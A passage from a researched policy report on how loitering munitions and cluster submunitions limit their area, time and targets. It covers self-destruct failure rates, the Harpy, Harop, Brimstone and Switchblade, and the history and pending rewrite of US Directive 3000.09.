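According to a presentation by Norwegian People's Aid, the study informed the negotiations on the 2008 convention, and governments did not exempt submunitions merely for having self-destruct. The debate has since resumed. Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 that it was leaving the convention, and Norwegian People's Aid later reissued the study and rejected claims that any manufacturer can achieve a 1 percent failure rate in combat. It added that even at that rate, the submunitions fired at southern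 Lebanon in 2006 would have left about 40,000 duds.

### American mines in the Gulf War

American mines had a much stronger test record. The Department of Defense told GAO that self-destruct worked in 99.99 percent of mines and self-deactivation in more than 99.999 percent. Over 14 years, testers had laid almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground, and none was live afterward. By the rule of three, this shows a failure rate below about 0.005 percent, or one in 22,000, under proving-ground conditions. The tests are good support for the self-destruct figure, but the self-deactivation figure would require about 300,000 trials of self-deactivation without a failure.

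US forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines during the 1991 Gulf War. At a failure rate of 0.01 percent, about 12 of them would have been duds. Conventional Munitions Systems, an American company that cleared one of Kuwait's seven clearance sectors, reported finding 1,977 duds in that sector alone.

Some of these counts are doubtful. The company listed 746 anti-tank mines of one artillery-fired type, but the military had records of firing only 432. The Department of Defense suggested that workers had misidentified some of the munitions. The counts for Gator mines, which aircraft drop, don't have this problem. The company found 1,046 Gator duds in its sector, and American aircraft had dropped 116,770 Gators in the whole war. Even if the other six sectors and Iraq contained no duds, 0.9 percent of the Gators were duds, which is 90 times the claimed rate.

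The Department of Defense replied that GAO's draft contained factual errors and speculation. GAO answered that the department had provided no figures to challenge the company's main finding, and that another Pentagon study had used the same data to estimate clean-up costs. A Pentagon official who visited the operation in 1992 had also considered its records thorough and accurate.

Some Pentagon experts suggested that US forces might have used many more mines than they recorded, but this can't explain much of the gap. At a failure rate of 0.01 percent, 1,046 duds would require more than ten million Gators, almost five times as many mines as US forces had brought to the region.

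More plausibly, the claim and the count measured different things. In Gator tests, 3 percent of the anti-tank mines and 5 percent of the anti-personnel mines that survived landing did not arm. At those rates, several thousand Gators would have failed to arm in the Gulf War, more than enough to account for those the company found. A self-destruct rate based on armed mines may leave these out. However, the company's staff treated the duds as dangerous, and some reported that what they took to be Gators exploded for no apparent reason more than a year after the war. The mines' batteries should have been dead long before then, and the staff suspected that the desert heat had caused the explosions.

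The Army's own field manual also gave a higher failure rate than the official claim. Its 1998 edition states that 2 to 5 percent of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended. In a later test of the Volcano system, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way, but only one of the 66 was a dud that could still explode, and 24 had not armed. One dangerous dud in 564 is well above one in 10,000, though a single failure is weak evidence. All American mines since 1970 have used the same self-destruct and self-deactivation design, so GAO considered similar failures possible in the other types.

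Bomb-disposal teams normally leave dud Gator mines alone for 22 days, the longest self-destruct setting plus a safety margin of about half that time, and then blow them up from a distance.

### The CBU-105 in Yemen

The American CBU-105 is closer to an autonomous munition than the M85 or the Gator, because its submunitions search for targets. An aircraft drops the bomb, which releases ten canisters, and each canister releases four warheads called skeets. A skeet is designed to detect and classify a target such as an armored vehicle, then fire a jet of metal down at it. If it finds no target, it should destroy itself. In a data sheet quoted by the news site Truthout, the manufacturer, Textron, advertised two redundant self-destruct modes and a timed self-deactivation that would leave "a clean battlefield". Textron claimed a reliability above 99 percent.

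Human Rights Watch (2016) found failures in at least three attacks by the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen. After an attack near a cement factory in Amran on February 15, 2016, workers photographed one canister with all four skeets still attached, two canisters with two each, and another unexploded skeet on the ground. Nine skeets are 23 percent of a single bomb's load, and they would be 1 percent or less of the total only if aircraft had dropped at least 23 bombs there. Human Rights Watch does not give the number of bombs, and its researchers looked for remnants rather than skeets that had worked, so the attack's failure rate can't be calculated. The photographs still show how two backups can fail together, since eight of the nine skeets had never left their canisters.

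Skeets that stay attached to their canisters may also fall outside the American reliability standard. US policy allowed the export of cluster munitions only if they left no more than 1 percent unexploded "after arming". An attached skeet may never have armed, so a weapon could meet the standard and still leave explosives on the ground.

A Textron spokesman replied that the company could not be held liable for misuse of the weapon, which he said was made to target armored vehicles, not people. The reply addresses the complaint about attacks near civilians, but not the one about skeets that failed to separate or explode. Human Rights Watch documented no armored vehicles at any of the strike sites it examined. The CBU-105 also doesn't qualify for the 2008 convention's exemption, which requires fewer than ten submunitions, because each bomb carries 40 skeets.

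Carey (2026) reports in *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* that cluster munitions continued to cause casualties in these wars in 2025, and that civilians suffered most. Casualty counts can't show how often self-destruct fails. Measuring the failure rate would take a search like the one in Lebanon, with a count of the duds, the number of submunitions fired and a record of which types had self-destruct.

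### How far the evidence applies to loitering munitions

The M85's dud rate of about 10 percent does not predict how often loitering munitions will fail. A spinning artillery shell ejects the M85 along with 48 others, and much of the damage to them happens in those first moments. A loitering munition usually has a gentler launch and more room for separate circuits. It also has a computer that can check the fuze during flight, and it may be able to land. The CBU-105 is a closer comparison in that its skeets have sensors and electronic self-destruct, but they still have to separate from a canister in midair.

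If an enemy shoots down a loitering munition, the crash may break the circuit that should trigger self-destruct. That leaves only self-deactivation, which may take longer than planned if the fuze draws on the main battery. For example, an electric munition with an endurance of two hours that crashes after ten minutes still has most of its energy on board. A separate small battery for the fuze would avoid this, because it could run down independently of the main battery.

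Self-destruct in autonomous munitions is likely to depend on arming too, in some form. If it can work only after the munition has armed, it won't destroy one that crashes unarmed on the way to its area. An unarmed munition is less likely than an armed one to explode when someone touches it, but the cement-mixer test is a reason not to call it harmless. If self-destruct could work before arming, a fault could detonate the warhead near the crew.

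Testing is also harder for expensive weapons. If a loitering munition costs an assumed $50,000, showing a failure rate below 1 percent takes 300 flights without a failure and $15 million worth of munitions. A manufacturer that can afford only 60 flights can show at best that the rate is below about 5 percent. It could test the self-destruct device thousands of times on a bench for far less money, but those tests would miss crashes, jammed arming mechanisms and other faults that prevent a working device from operating.

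An attack with loitering munitions will usually leave fewer duds than one with cluster munitions, because each loitering munition has only one warhead. If 30 munitions expire without attacking and 10 percent fail to neutralize themselves, three duds are left on the ground. Each may contain much more explosive than the 44 grams in an M85, and they may lie many kilometers apart. The 1996 protocol requires armies to record the estimated location, number, type and self-destruct time of mines they deliver from a distance, so that clearance teams know where to look and how long to wait. A similar record for loitering munitions would be harder to keep, since a munition that has lost its radio link can't transmit its final position.

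## How loitering munitions in service apply the limits

The answers to five questions show how a weapon applies the limits: who sets the area, what ends the search, which targets the weapon may attack, what it does if it finds none, and whether an operator can call it off. Most of the public answers come from manufacturers, who advertise range and accuracy but rarely describe what their weapons do after an unsuccessful search.

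### Harpy and Harop

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes the Harpy, a radar-hunting drone from the early 1990s, and IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls the current version "fully autonomous". According to The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), an article IAI helped prepare, the crew programs a loitering area before launch, and the Harpy flies there by itself and circles. It compares the signals it receives with a database of known air-defense radars and dives when it finds a match. If the radar goes silent, the Harpy breaks off the attack. Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023) adds that it then resumes circling, which the HARM that hit the house near Sofia could not do.

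The Harpy's loitering area determines where it circles, but not necessarily where it may attack. The seeker may pick up a radar well beyond the edge of the area, and IAI's brochure does not state whether the munition would reject it. The time limit is also loose. Watts and Bode give an endurance of nine hours and record no shorter limit that a crew can set. Nine hours is more than three times the minimum endurance that Scharre and Horowitz calculated from the Harpy's range and top speed.

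An unused Harpy cannot land. According to The Aviationist, IAI left out landing gear and parachutes to save cost and weight. Watts and Bode report that crews can program a newer version, the Harpy NG, to attack a secondary target or ditch in a designated area if it doesn't find its main target. The warhead may still be dangerous after ditching, and IAI's brochure mentions neither self-destruct nor self-deactivation.

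The automatic abort protects a radar if its crew stops transmitting, but not a technician who walks up to a radar that is still transmitting, because the Harpy has no camera. IAI developed a data link for the Harpy in the early 2000s that would let people designate targets remotely, but it is unclear whether Harpy operators use such a link to approve or cancel attacks.

The later Harop has the same general shape but carries day and night cameras instead of the radar seeker. It flies to its loitering area by itself, and an operator up to about 200 kilometers away then watches the video, picks a target and starts the attack. The operator therefore decides the target type. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) lists command posts, supply depots, tanks, air defenses and unmanned vessels as targets. According to Armenia's defense ministry, Azerbaijan used a Harop in 2016 against a bus carrying Armenian volunteers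 and killed seven of them.

The operator can call off a Harop during its dive and use it again within its nine-hour flight time. This matters for restraint because cancelling an ordinary missile's attack usually means losing the missile. The operator can call off the Harop only while the communication link works. IAI writes in its brochure that the Harop overcomes communication problems because it is immune to satellite navigation jamming, but a munition can still lose its video link while its navigation works. The brochure does not explain what the Harop does if it loses that link or runs out of fuel.

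Sources disagree about whether the Harop can also attack without an operator. The War Zone's *Meet Israel's 'Suicide Squad' of Self-Sacrificing Drones* describes a version that can carry a radar seeker and attack autonomously, while IAI's current brochure lists only cameras and human control. The brochure is the better evidence for what IAI sells today, but it is weaker evidence for Harops sold years ago.

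### Brimstone's target box

Brimstone is a British missile that aircraft fire at armored vehicles. It doesn't loiter, but its autonomous mode has the best-documented area limit of the weapons compared here. According to CSIS, a Washington research institute, a crew that cannot see its targets programs the missile to search a specific area and strike vehicles inside a "kill box". Army Technology, a trade website, lists three ways to confine the search. The missile can start searching only after it passes a given point, which lets it fly over friendly troops. It can also stop searching beyond a chosen area and accept targets only within a specified area.

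There is less evidence for self-destruction. A briefing to the Precision Strike Association (2006) lists "self destruct" alongside the search's start and stop points among the settings a crew would enter, but under a heading for future features. Wikipedia's *Brimstone (missile)* states that the missile destroys itself if it finds no target in the designated area. The two accounts are consistent, but neither gives a failure rate.

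The box also limits how long the missile can search. A missile flying at an assumed 400 meters per second crosses a four-kilometer box in ten seconds, and the Harpy's nine hours are 3,240 times as long. A family could still drive into the box between the crew's last look and the missile's arrival, but the search adds at most about ten seconds to the age of the crew's information.

Firing more missiles than there are targets also increases the risk that one will attack the wrong object. CSIS notes that one aircraft can carry 12 or more Brimstones, and Army Technology reports that their software makes it less likely that two will hit the same vehicle. If a crew fires 12 into a box that contains five tanks, and each missile seeks a different target, seven will have no tank left to attack. Those seven should destroy themselves, but any that misidentifies a tractor as a tank will attack it. Spreading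 the missiles across targets wastes fewer of them on wrecks but leaves the surplus searching for other targets. The crew can limit this risk only by firing fewer missiles.

The manufacturer's data sheet, MBDA's *Brimstone* (2025), lists three modes for the missile: laser guidance, laser guidance combined with radar, and fire-and-forget attacks on several targets at once. With laser guidance, a person marks the individual target. Britain added the laser after its rules of engagement in Afghanistan, which required a person in control of each attack, ruled out the original fire-and-forget missile.

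### LOCAAS and Switchblade

In the 1990s and early 2000s, Lockheed Martin developed the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) for the US Air Force, which wanted a munition that could search for vehicles over a much larger area. The small jet-powered munition would scan the ground with a laser and attack vehicles by itself. This is harder than the Harpy's task, because a parked missile launcher transmits no signal. The Air Force canceled the program before the weapon entered service, so its limits were never tested in war.

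Such a weapon would need very accurate recognition software, as a rough calculation shows. If a munition flies at 100 meters per second and scans a strip 600 meters wide, it covers 108 square kilometers in half an hour. With two civilian vehicles per square kilometer, it passes about 216 of them. At the 2 percent error rate assumed for the tank example, it would mislabel about four if it examined them all.

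The operator of the American Switchblade 300 chooses its target. The munition weighs 2.5 kilograms, fits in a backpack and flies for 15 minutes. According to Watts and Bode, the operator watches its video, designates a target on the screen and arms the munition, which then follows the target by itself, even if the target moves. The manufacturer, AeroVironment, advertises a "wave-off" function for cases such as a civilian entering the area.

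A wave-off takes time. Suppose the munition dives at 45 meters per second, the operator takes two seconds to notice a child and react, the signal takes half a second, and the munition needs another second and a half to pull clear. The munition travels 180 meters in those four seconds, so a wave-off cannot protect anyone who comes into view when it is closer than that, even if the link works perfectly.

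Watts and Bode record no self-destruct function for the Switchblade 300, but this is weak evidence that it lacks one. Their catalogue has headings for range, endurance, targets and human control, but none for permitted areas or self-neutralization.

### Technical capability and declared human control

The catalogue is part of *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), which uses public sources to examine 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 countries have acquired. Manufacturers present most of the 24 as having a human in the loop, and a majority reportedly have a call-off function. All 24 appear to have some automatic navigation, and at least eight seem to have software that recognizes targets or objects. Bode and Watts conclude that many munitions have a "latent" ability to find and attack targets without a person, whatever their makers say about human control.

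They warn that an army under pressure may start to use this ability, and that even if it doesn't, a stressed operator may approve whatever the software suggests. They quote an AeroVironment official as saying that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today".

The evidence for latent autonomy is uneven. Recognition software may only draw a box around a vehicle on the operator's screen, and turning that into a weapon that attacks by itself takes more development and testing. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, quoted in the study, points out that autonomy in company advertising often means steering toward a target that a person has already identified. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate autonomy to customers and play it down to diplomats. Eight munitions out of 24 are enough to show a trend, but not to establish that most loitering munitions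 could already attack by themselves.

Bode and Watts are harder to dispute when they write that they cannot know from public sources whether armies use these abilities in practice. Wreckage can show what kind of munition exploded, but it rarely shows whether a person approved the attack.

The study's argument about area depends on limits that are missing from the public record. The anti-personnel and anti-armor munitions in the catalogue have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometers, and the study treats everywhere within range as a place where an attack might happen. A circle with a radius of 50 kilometers covers about 7,850 square kilometers. If the operator can confine attacks to a ten-by-ten-kilometer square, the region at risk is 100 square kilometers, as long as the navigation is accurate. The density of people in the region matters as much as its size. Manufacturers advertise 18 of the 24 munitions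 for use in towns and cities, and 14 can attack people.

### One weapon in two categories

Some munitions change category when the operator changes a setting. IAI's Mini Harpy carries a radar seeker and cameras, and IAI advertises it as both fully autonomous and having a person in the loop. According to The Aviationist, it can select transmitting radars by itself, while an operator uses the cameras to choose targets that don't transmit. Watts and Bode describe a combination in which the radar seeker finds a target and points the camera at it, so a person can look before approving the attack. Under the US directive's definitions, the same munition would be autonomous, operator-supervised or semi-autonomous, depending on how the crew uses it.

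In other cases, only a procedure leaves the decision to attack with a human operator. The American company Anduril markets its Altius 600 and 700 drones as having an operator "on the loop". Just Security reports that the drones can carry out the whole mission by themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack.

Human approval can be thought of as a fifth condition in the fire gate:

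**attack allowed = area AND time AND class AND count AND operator approval**

If an army removes the fifth condition, human approval, the other four remain only if the designers included them. The designer of a Harpy had to decide in advance where it should circle and which radars it should recognize, because nobody would be watching. The designer of an operator-controlled drone may have left these decisions to the operator. Switching off the approval step in such a drone produces an autonomous munition with fewer fixed limits than one from the 1990s. The Dutch peace organization PAX warns in *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* that human approval "can easily be removed". Removing it is most dangerous in weapons whose makers relied on the operator to set the other limits.

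Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a munition chose its own target. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces allied with Libya's government had used Turkish Kargu-2 munitions against retreating fighters in 2020, and that the weapons needed no data link to attack. The head of STM, the manufacturer, responded that its AI is mostly for navigation. Bode and Watts note that the allegation takes up one paragraph of a report of more than 500 pages. A munition without a link might be choosing its own targets or completing an attack on a target that someone selected earlier, and the paragraph doesn't show which.

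### Drones without a link in Ukraine and Russia

Jamming has pushed both sides in Ukraine toward drones that need less contact with an operator. The most common step is to automate the end of the flight. The operator picks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone keeps following it if the signal fails. Just Security reports that in Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators still selected the final targets, while onboard software could adjust the flight path after the signal was lost. A drone that loses its link 500 meters from the target and flies at 25 meters per second follows that one target without an operator for 20 seconds. It can still mistake a nearby object for the target and hit it, but it has little time or area in which to find another.

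Russia's V2U is the main candidate for a drone that also searches for its targets. Ukrainian intelligence reported its use in February 2025 and called it autonomous, and according to Just Security it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS's 2026 analysis *Defining Autonomy* argues in one passage that nobody has fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Part of the disagreement may be over the definition of autonomy, since a drone that chooses its own target meets the Pentagon's definition but can still need people to plan its route.

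Neither account documents a permitted area, a time window or a self-destruct mechanism for the V2U. Its battery or fuel limits how long it can fly, and it may have software limits that Russia has not published. The missing information matters more for the V2U than for the long-range drones that strayed into the Baltic states. People had chosen those drones' targets before launch, whereas a drone that picks its own targets may keep searching for them after it strays across a border.

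Ukraine's position is also unclear. Bode and Watts quote a Ukrainian lieutenant colonel, Yaroslav Honchar, who said in 2022 that Ukraine already carried out "fully robotic operations, without human intervention". Honchar did not say whether those operations included choosing targets. CSIS describes narrower functions, such as recognizing targets and helping with navigation, as routine in Ukraine by 2026.

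### New American systems

The United States is preparing to buy such weapons in much larger numbers. CSIS puts the 2025 budget of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group at $225 million and the group's request for fiscal year 2027 at about $54 billion, 240 times as much. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by October 1, 2027, and that its mission includes building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The memo's published aims concern speed, numbers and cost, not engagement limits.

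Just Security gives no permitted area, time window or self-destruct function for the Altius, AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 or Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing the link. Just Security also finds no report that the United States has deployed an offensive weapon that is fully autonomous in use, though the Pentagon has not directly ruled this out.

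The table compares the weapons on the five questions. "Maker" marks an answer based on the manufacturer's statements, and "unknown" means the answer is not in the sources discussed here.

| Weapon | Area | What ends the search | Permitted targets | If it finds no target | Call-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Crew sets a loitering area (maker); unknown whether it confines attacks | Nine-hour endurance (maker) | Radars in its database (maker) | Newer version can ditch in a chosen area (press report); self-destruct unknown | Automatic if the radar goes silent (maker); by an operator unknown |
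| Harop | Crew sets a loitering area (maker) | Nine-hour endurance (maker) | Whatever the operator selects (maker) | Unknown | Yes (maker) |
| Brimstone, autonomous mode | Crew sets a target box (trade press, CSIS) | End of the box (trade press) | Vehicles (CSIS) | Self-destruct (weak sources) | Unknown |
| Switchblade 300 | Operator steers or sets a route (maker) | 15-minute endurance (maker) | Whatever the operator selects (maker) | Unknown | Yes (maker) |
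| V2U | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Reportedly works without an operator |
| Altius 600 and 700 | Unknown | Unknown | Operator approves each target (maker) | Unknown | Yes (maker) |

The column on what a munition does when it finds no target has the most gaps. Buyers care most about what a weapon does when it succeeds, and the people who live where unused munitions come down have no part in the sale.

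### What cheap mass production does to the limits

Bode and Watts cite an estimate of $6,000 for a Switchblade 300 but consider about $50,000 more likely, compared with roughly $140,000 for a Hellfire missile. Many of the small drones in Ukraine cost far less than either. Low prices make some limits easier to build into a weapon and others harder.

Limits in software cost almost nothing per drone. Once programmers have written a check on time or position, they can copy it to a million drones, although the position check is useful only if the drone can determine its position. Short time windows are also more affordable when each drone is cheap.

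Limits that need hardware add to the price of every drone. Suppose an army has $50 million and can buy drones for $500 each, or for $550 with a separate fuze battery and a self-destruct circuit. It can buy 100,000 plain drones or about 90,900 safer ones. If 10 percent of the plain drones and 2 percent of the safer ones are duds, the number of duds falls from 10,000 to about 1,800. The army gives up about ten drones for every nine duds it avoids. A country that expects to farm the land after the war might accept that trade, but one short of drones and firing into enemy territory probably would not.

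Cheap drones are also cheaper to test. Showing a failure rate below 1 percent takes 300 flights, which at $500 per drone would use up only $150,000 worth of drones. But CSIS counts around 400 types of drone in Ukrainian service, and testing all of them this way would take 120,000 flights. Workshops that change a battery or fuze every few weeks would have to restart the tests after each change.

Some small designs can return more easily than large ones. IAI's Rotem, a quadcopter that a single soldier can carry, flies back and lands if the operator cancels the attack. According to The Aviationist, a safety mechanism makes it safe to recover, and the operator can remove the warhead. A quadcopter needs no landing gear or runway, so the savings that left the Harpy unable to land don't apply.

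Of these limits, human approval requires the most additional people as the number of munitions grows. CSIS estimates that a single strike with a small piloted drone takes three to six people, so a thousand strikes a day would need up to 6,000 people if each crew flew once. Manufacturers already promise to reduce the number of people needed. The Polish company WB Group claims that one operator can control ten of its Warmate munitions in a coordinated attack. If all ten start a 20-second dive together, the operator has an average of two seconds for each.

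## What US policy and the Geneva talks ask for

An operator with two seconds for each munition can barely control an attack, so most of the control has to come from limits fixed before launch. The main US policy on those limits is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in November 2012 and replaced in January 2023. It is an order to the department's own staff, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress, and it does not bind other countries. Governments have discussed international rules in Geneva since 2014 but have not agreed on a treaty.

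### From a time limit to a time and area limit

Under the 2012 text, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons had to complete engagements "in a timeframe consistent with commander and operator intentions". If they could not, they had to end the engagement or request more input from a human operator. In 2023 the Department of Defense kept this rule and extended it to cover geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints".

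Suppose a munition drifts out of its permitted area with 20 minutes left in its time window. It could comply with the 2012 clause by finishing an attack outside the area before the window closes, but the 2023 clause requires it to end the engagement or ask the operator for input.

Neither text sets a maximum time or area. Both require the weapon to stay within what its commander and operator intended, so a nine-hour search of an entire province meets the clause if they intended it. The directive separately requires the people who authorize and operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Setting far too wide an area could break those rules even if the weapon stayed within its limits.

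The update also lowered the level of certainty the department requires. In 2012, testing, training and tactics were to "ensure" that weapons met these requirements, but in 2023 they were only to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons did. The new standard is weaker, although no number of successful tests could have fully met the old one. The change is also incomplete, because the 2023 section on testing still gives its purpose as "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated.

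Both versions of the directive require weapons to work against enemies who adapt. The 2023 version limits this to enemies taking "realistic and practicable countermeasures", so testers can ignore far-fetched ones. The stray drones in the Baltic states show that jamming and false satellite signals are realistic. A test of an area limit under perfect satellite reception would therefore be weak evidence that a munition meets the directive.

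Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the new text revised the policy without radically changing it, and called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security concerns about autonomous weapons. That fairly describes the overall approach, which still allows such weapons after a review. But the area requirement is an improvement for the narrower purpose of keeping a munition within geographic limits.

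### No numbers and no self-destruct rule

The 2023 directive sets no maximum failure rate, flight time, area or number of attacks. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. Those thresholds could be numbers, but the directive leaves them to be set elsewhere. The rules for rocket ranges and scatterable mines do include numerical thresholds.

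Under the directive, the standard for testing depends on how bad an unintended engagement could be. This makes sense, because a false attack in an empty stretch of ocean usually does less harm than one in a town. It also gives the department a lot of discretion, since officials could accept 60 flights without a failure or require 3,000, and call either result "sufficient confidence".

Neither version of the directive requires munitions to self-destruct or self-deactivate. A munition meets the directive's requirement to end its engagement if it stops attacking when its time runs out, even if it then falls into a field with its warhead still live. The directive excludes mines and unexploded ordnance, so it does not cover a munition that has become a dud.

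Two other provisions come closer. Designers have to follow Military Standard 882E, the department's general standard for system safety, which could lead them to add a self-destruct mechanism. The 2023 text also requires weapons with AI to follow the department's ethical principles, one of which calls for the ability "to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". That wording doesn't cover a munition that searches correctly and finds nothing, because it is behaving as intended.

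### What the testing duty covers

Both versions require verification, which checks that the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it does what its users need. Engineers then test the system during development, and military users test it under realistic conditions. The tests must include an analysis of unanticipated behavior that emerges from the system as a whole. For example, a recognizer and a fire gate might each pass their own tests, but a delay between them could let the gate approve an attack using a position several seconds old.

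A weapon's software can change long after these tests. The 2012 text required new verification and testing after any change, including rerunning earlier tests to show that critical safety features still worked. The 2023 text calls for "appropriate" verification and testing, and lets the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation decide how much is needed for a new operating state. A mode in which a munition keeps searching after losing satellite positioning would be a new operating state, even if the recognition software stayed the same.

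The 2023 text also requires tests to confirm that weapons with AI can be reprogrammed quickly. If a munition labels harvesters as tanks, its makers should be able to correct it during the same war. But a correction may introduce new errors, so quick reprogramming is safe only if testers can check the corrections just as quickly.

That may become harder. Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the operational testing office's funding by two-thirds. The office must set standards for realistic tests, approve major programs' test plans and judge whether weapons have met those standards.

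### The missing rule on lost communications

The 2012 directive required designers to make sure that semi-autonomous weapons on board unmanned platforms, or integrated with them, would not select and attack new targets by themselves if jamming or another failure cut communications. The weapon could still attack a target that an authorized operator had already selected. For example, a drone that lost its link 500 meters from a chosen tank could finish its dive, but it could not switch to a second tank if the first was gone.

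The 2023 text has no such rule, but its definitions have some of the same effect. Under them, a semi-autonomous weapon with an added mode for picking its own targets after losing the link counts as having an autonomous mode, so it needs senior approval. Senior officials could also approve a weapon that broke the 2012 rule.

The 2023 text dropped an instruction that testers could check directly by jamming the link and watching what the weapon did. The classification now depends on how the makers intend the weapon to function, which is harder to check in a drone that already has the software to recognize targets.

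Neither version has a lost-communications rule for fully autonomous munitions, which are meant to work without a link. Control over them depends on the time and area requirements, and on operator input only if the operator can still reach them.

### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

An autonomous munition that hunts for radars or tanks needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before it enters operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

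In the first review, the officials verify that the design keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and that if it cannot, the weapon stops or requests operator input. They also check that commanders can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, that testing plans are in place and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. The 2023 text adds a check that the design and the planned use account for "risks to non-targets", because the engagement limits do not protect people close to a target, such as a family living beside an enemy radar.

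The second review covers test results, training, the operator's controls, a plan for monitoring the weapon in service and a final legal review. Its list does not repeat the check on time and area, so the officials would see evidence about those limits only in the wider test results. This gap could matter most for a munition the department buys ready-made, because its development is already over.

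A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. Adding trucks to the target list of a weapon designed to attack radars would probably require one. Endurance is not among the criteria, so a new battery that tripled the search time might not need a new review unless it also changed the weapon's intended missions. The longer search would still make the operator's last look at the area much less useful.

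Semi-autonomous weapons without an autonomous mode are exempt from senior review, as are autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships from sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, and the 2023 text extends this exemption to the defense of drones and unmanned vessels. These defensive systems may select only equipment as targets, but people inside the equipment can still be killed, as they were in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

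No exemption covers an autonomous munition that searches for targets to destroy. The exemption for defensive weapons also excludes attacks on people. The 2012 text left out systems that select humans as targets, and the 2023 text limits the exemption to systems that attack materiel. Under either text, senior officials may still approve a weapon that attacks people.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases. Under the 2012 text, a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 text drops that exception, although a separate paragraph still requires the military services to legally review the weapons they acquire. The waiver does not apply to the general policy on time and area, so a munition fielded under a waiver must still respect its limits. However, the three officials do not have to verify that it can.

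There is little public evidence of how strictly officials apply the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson as saying in March 2019, more than six years after the directive came out, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. The department may have developed no weapon of this kind, or it may have found that each one qualified for an exemption.

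Congress receives more information than the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the department must tell Congress about changes to the directive within 30 days and report each year on approvals and deployments. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarizes a provision on notification of waivers.

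### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on June 5, gave the secretary of war (the administration's title for the secretary of defense) 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. Just Security described the update as still pending on July 24, and no new text appears to have been published by early December. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, but it may no longer be in force, because the department may have issued an update without releasing it.

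The memorandum also requires a review every year. CSIS points out that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The department could use annual reviews to correct gaps quickly, such as the missing rule on lost communications, but it could also loosen a limit a little each year. A munition can take years to develop, so the requirements its designers work toward may change before it enters service.

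The memorandum does not mention permitted areas, time windows or self-destruction. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An autonomous munition without a radio link cannot meet that definition in flight unless corrective action by its own software counts. The memorandum also tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" without explaining which barriers are unnecessary.

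Another provision bars any company from having the ability to disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on. It followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons because it considered them too unreliable. A manufacturer's remote off switch would presumably break this rule, but a self-destruct timer that the military orders and sets would not, because the company has no control over it after the sale.

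Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked the Pentagon how the new text would prevent attacks on American troops. In a letter, Gallego (2026) also warned that foreign adversaries might trigger incidents by manipulating weapons that the military had fielded in haste. They could do this with false satellite signals, for example. The United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in another country after such an incident, and the resignations in Latvia show how much political damage a single stray drone can do.

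NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require a human in the loop, and it sets out how officials can approve fully autonomous weapons, though the official's statement may describe how the military has used its weapons. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that the rewrite did not worry him greatly because the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should write the human role into law.

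An army has good reasons to avoid weapons that hit its own troops or miss the enemy. It has less incentive to prevent later harm to other people, such as injuries from duds in a foreign field.

### Bills in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defense bill on June 10, 2026. According to Liang, the draft would write the directive's review process into law, so the department could no longer remove it alone. The draft would also require records of how weapons select targets and a repository of failures and near misses. For example, if a fire gate stopped a munition from diving at a bus, a record of the near miss could reveal a recognition error before the error killed anyone.

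The draft would also require operator supervision, ways to stop an attack, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. Similar Senate bill text published by GovInfo requires supervision and the power to intervene "when appropriate given system design", and requires both only "to the maximum extent practicable". Under this wording, the makers of a munition without a radio could argue that its design makes intervention inappropriate.

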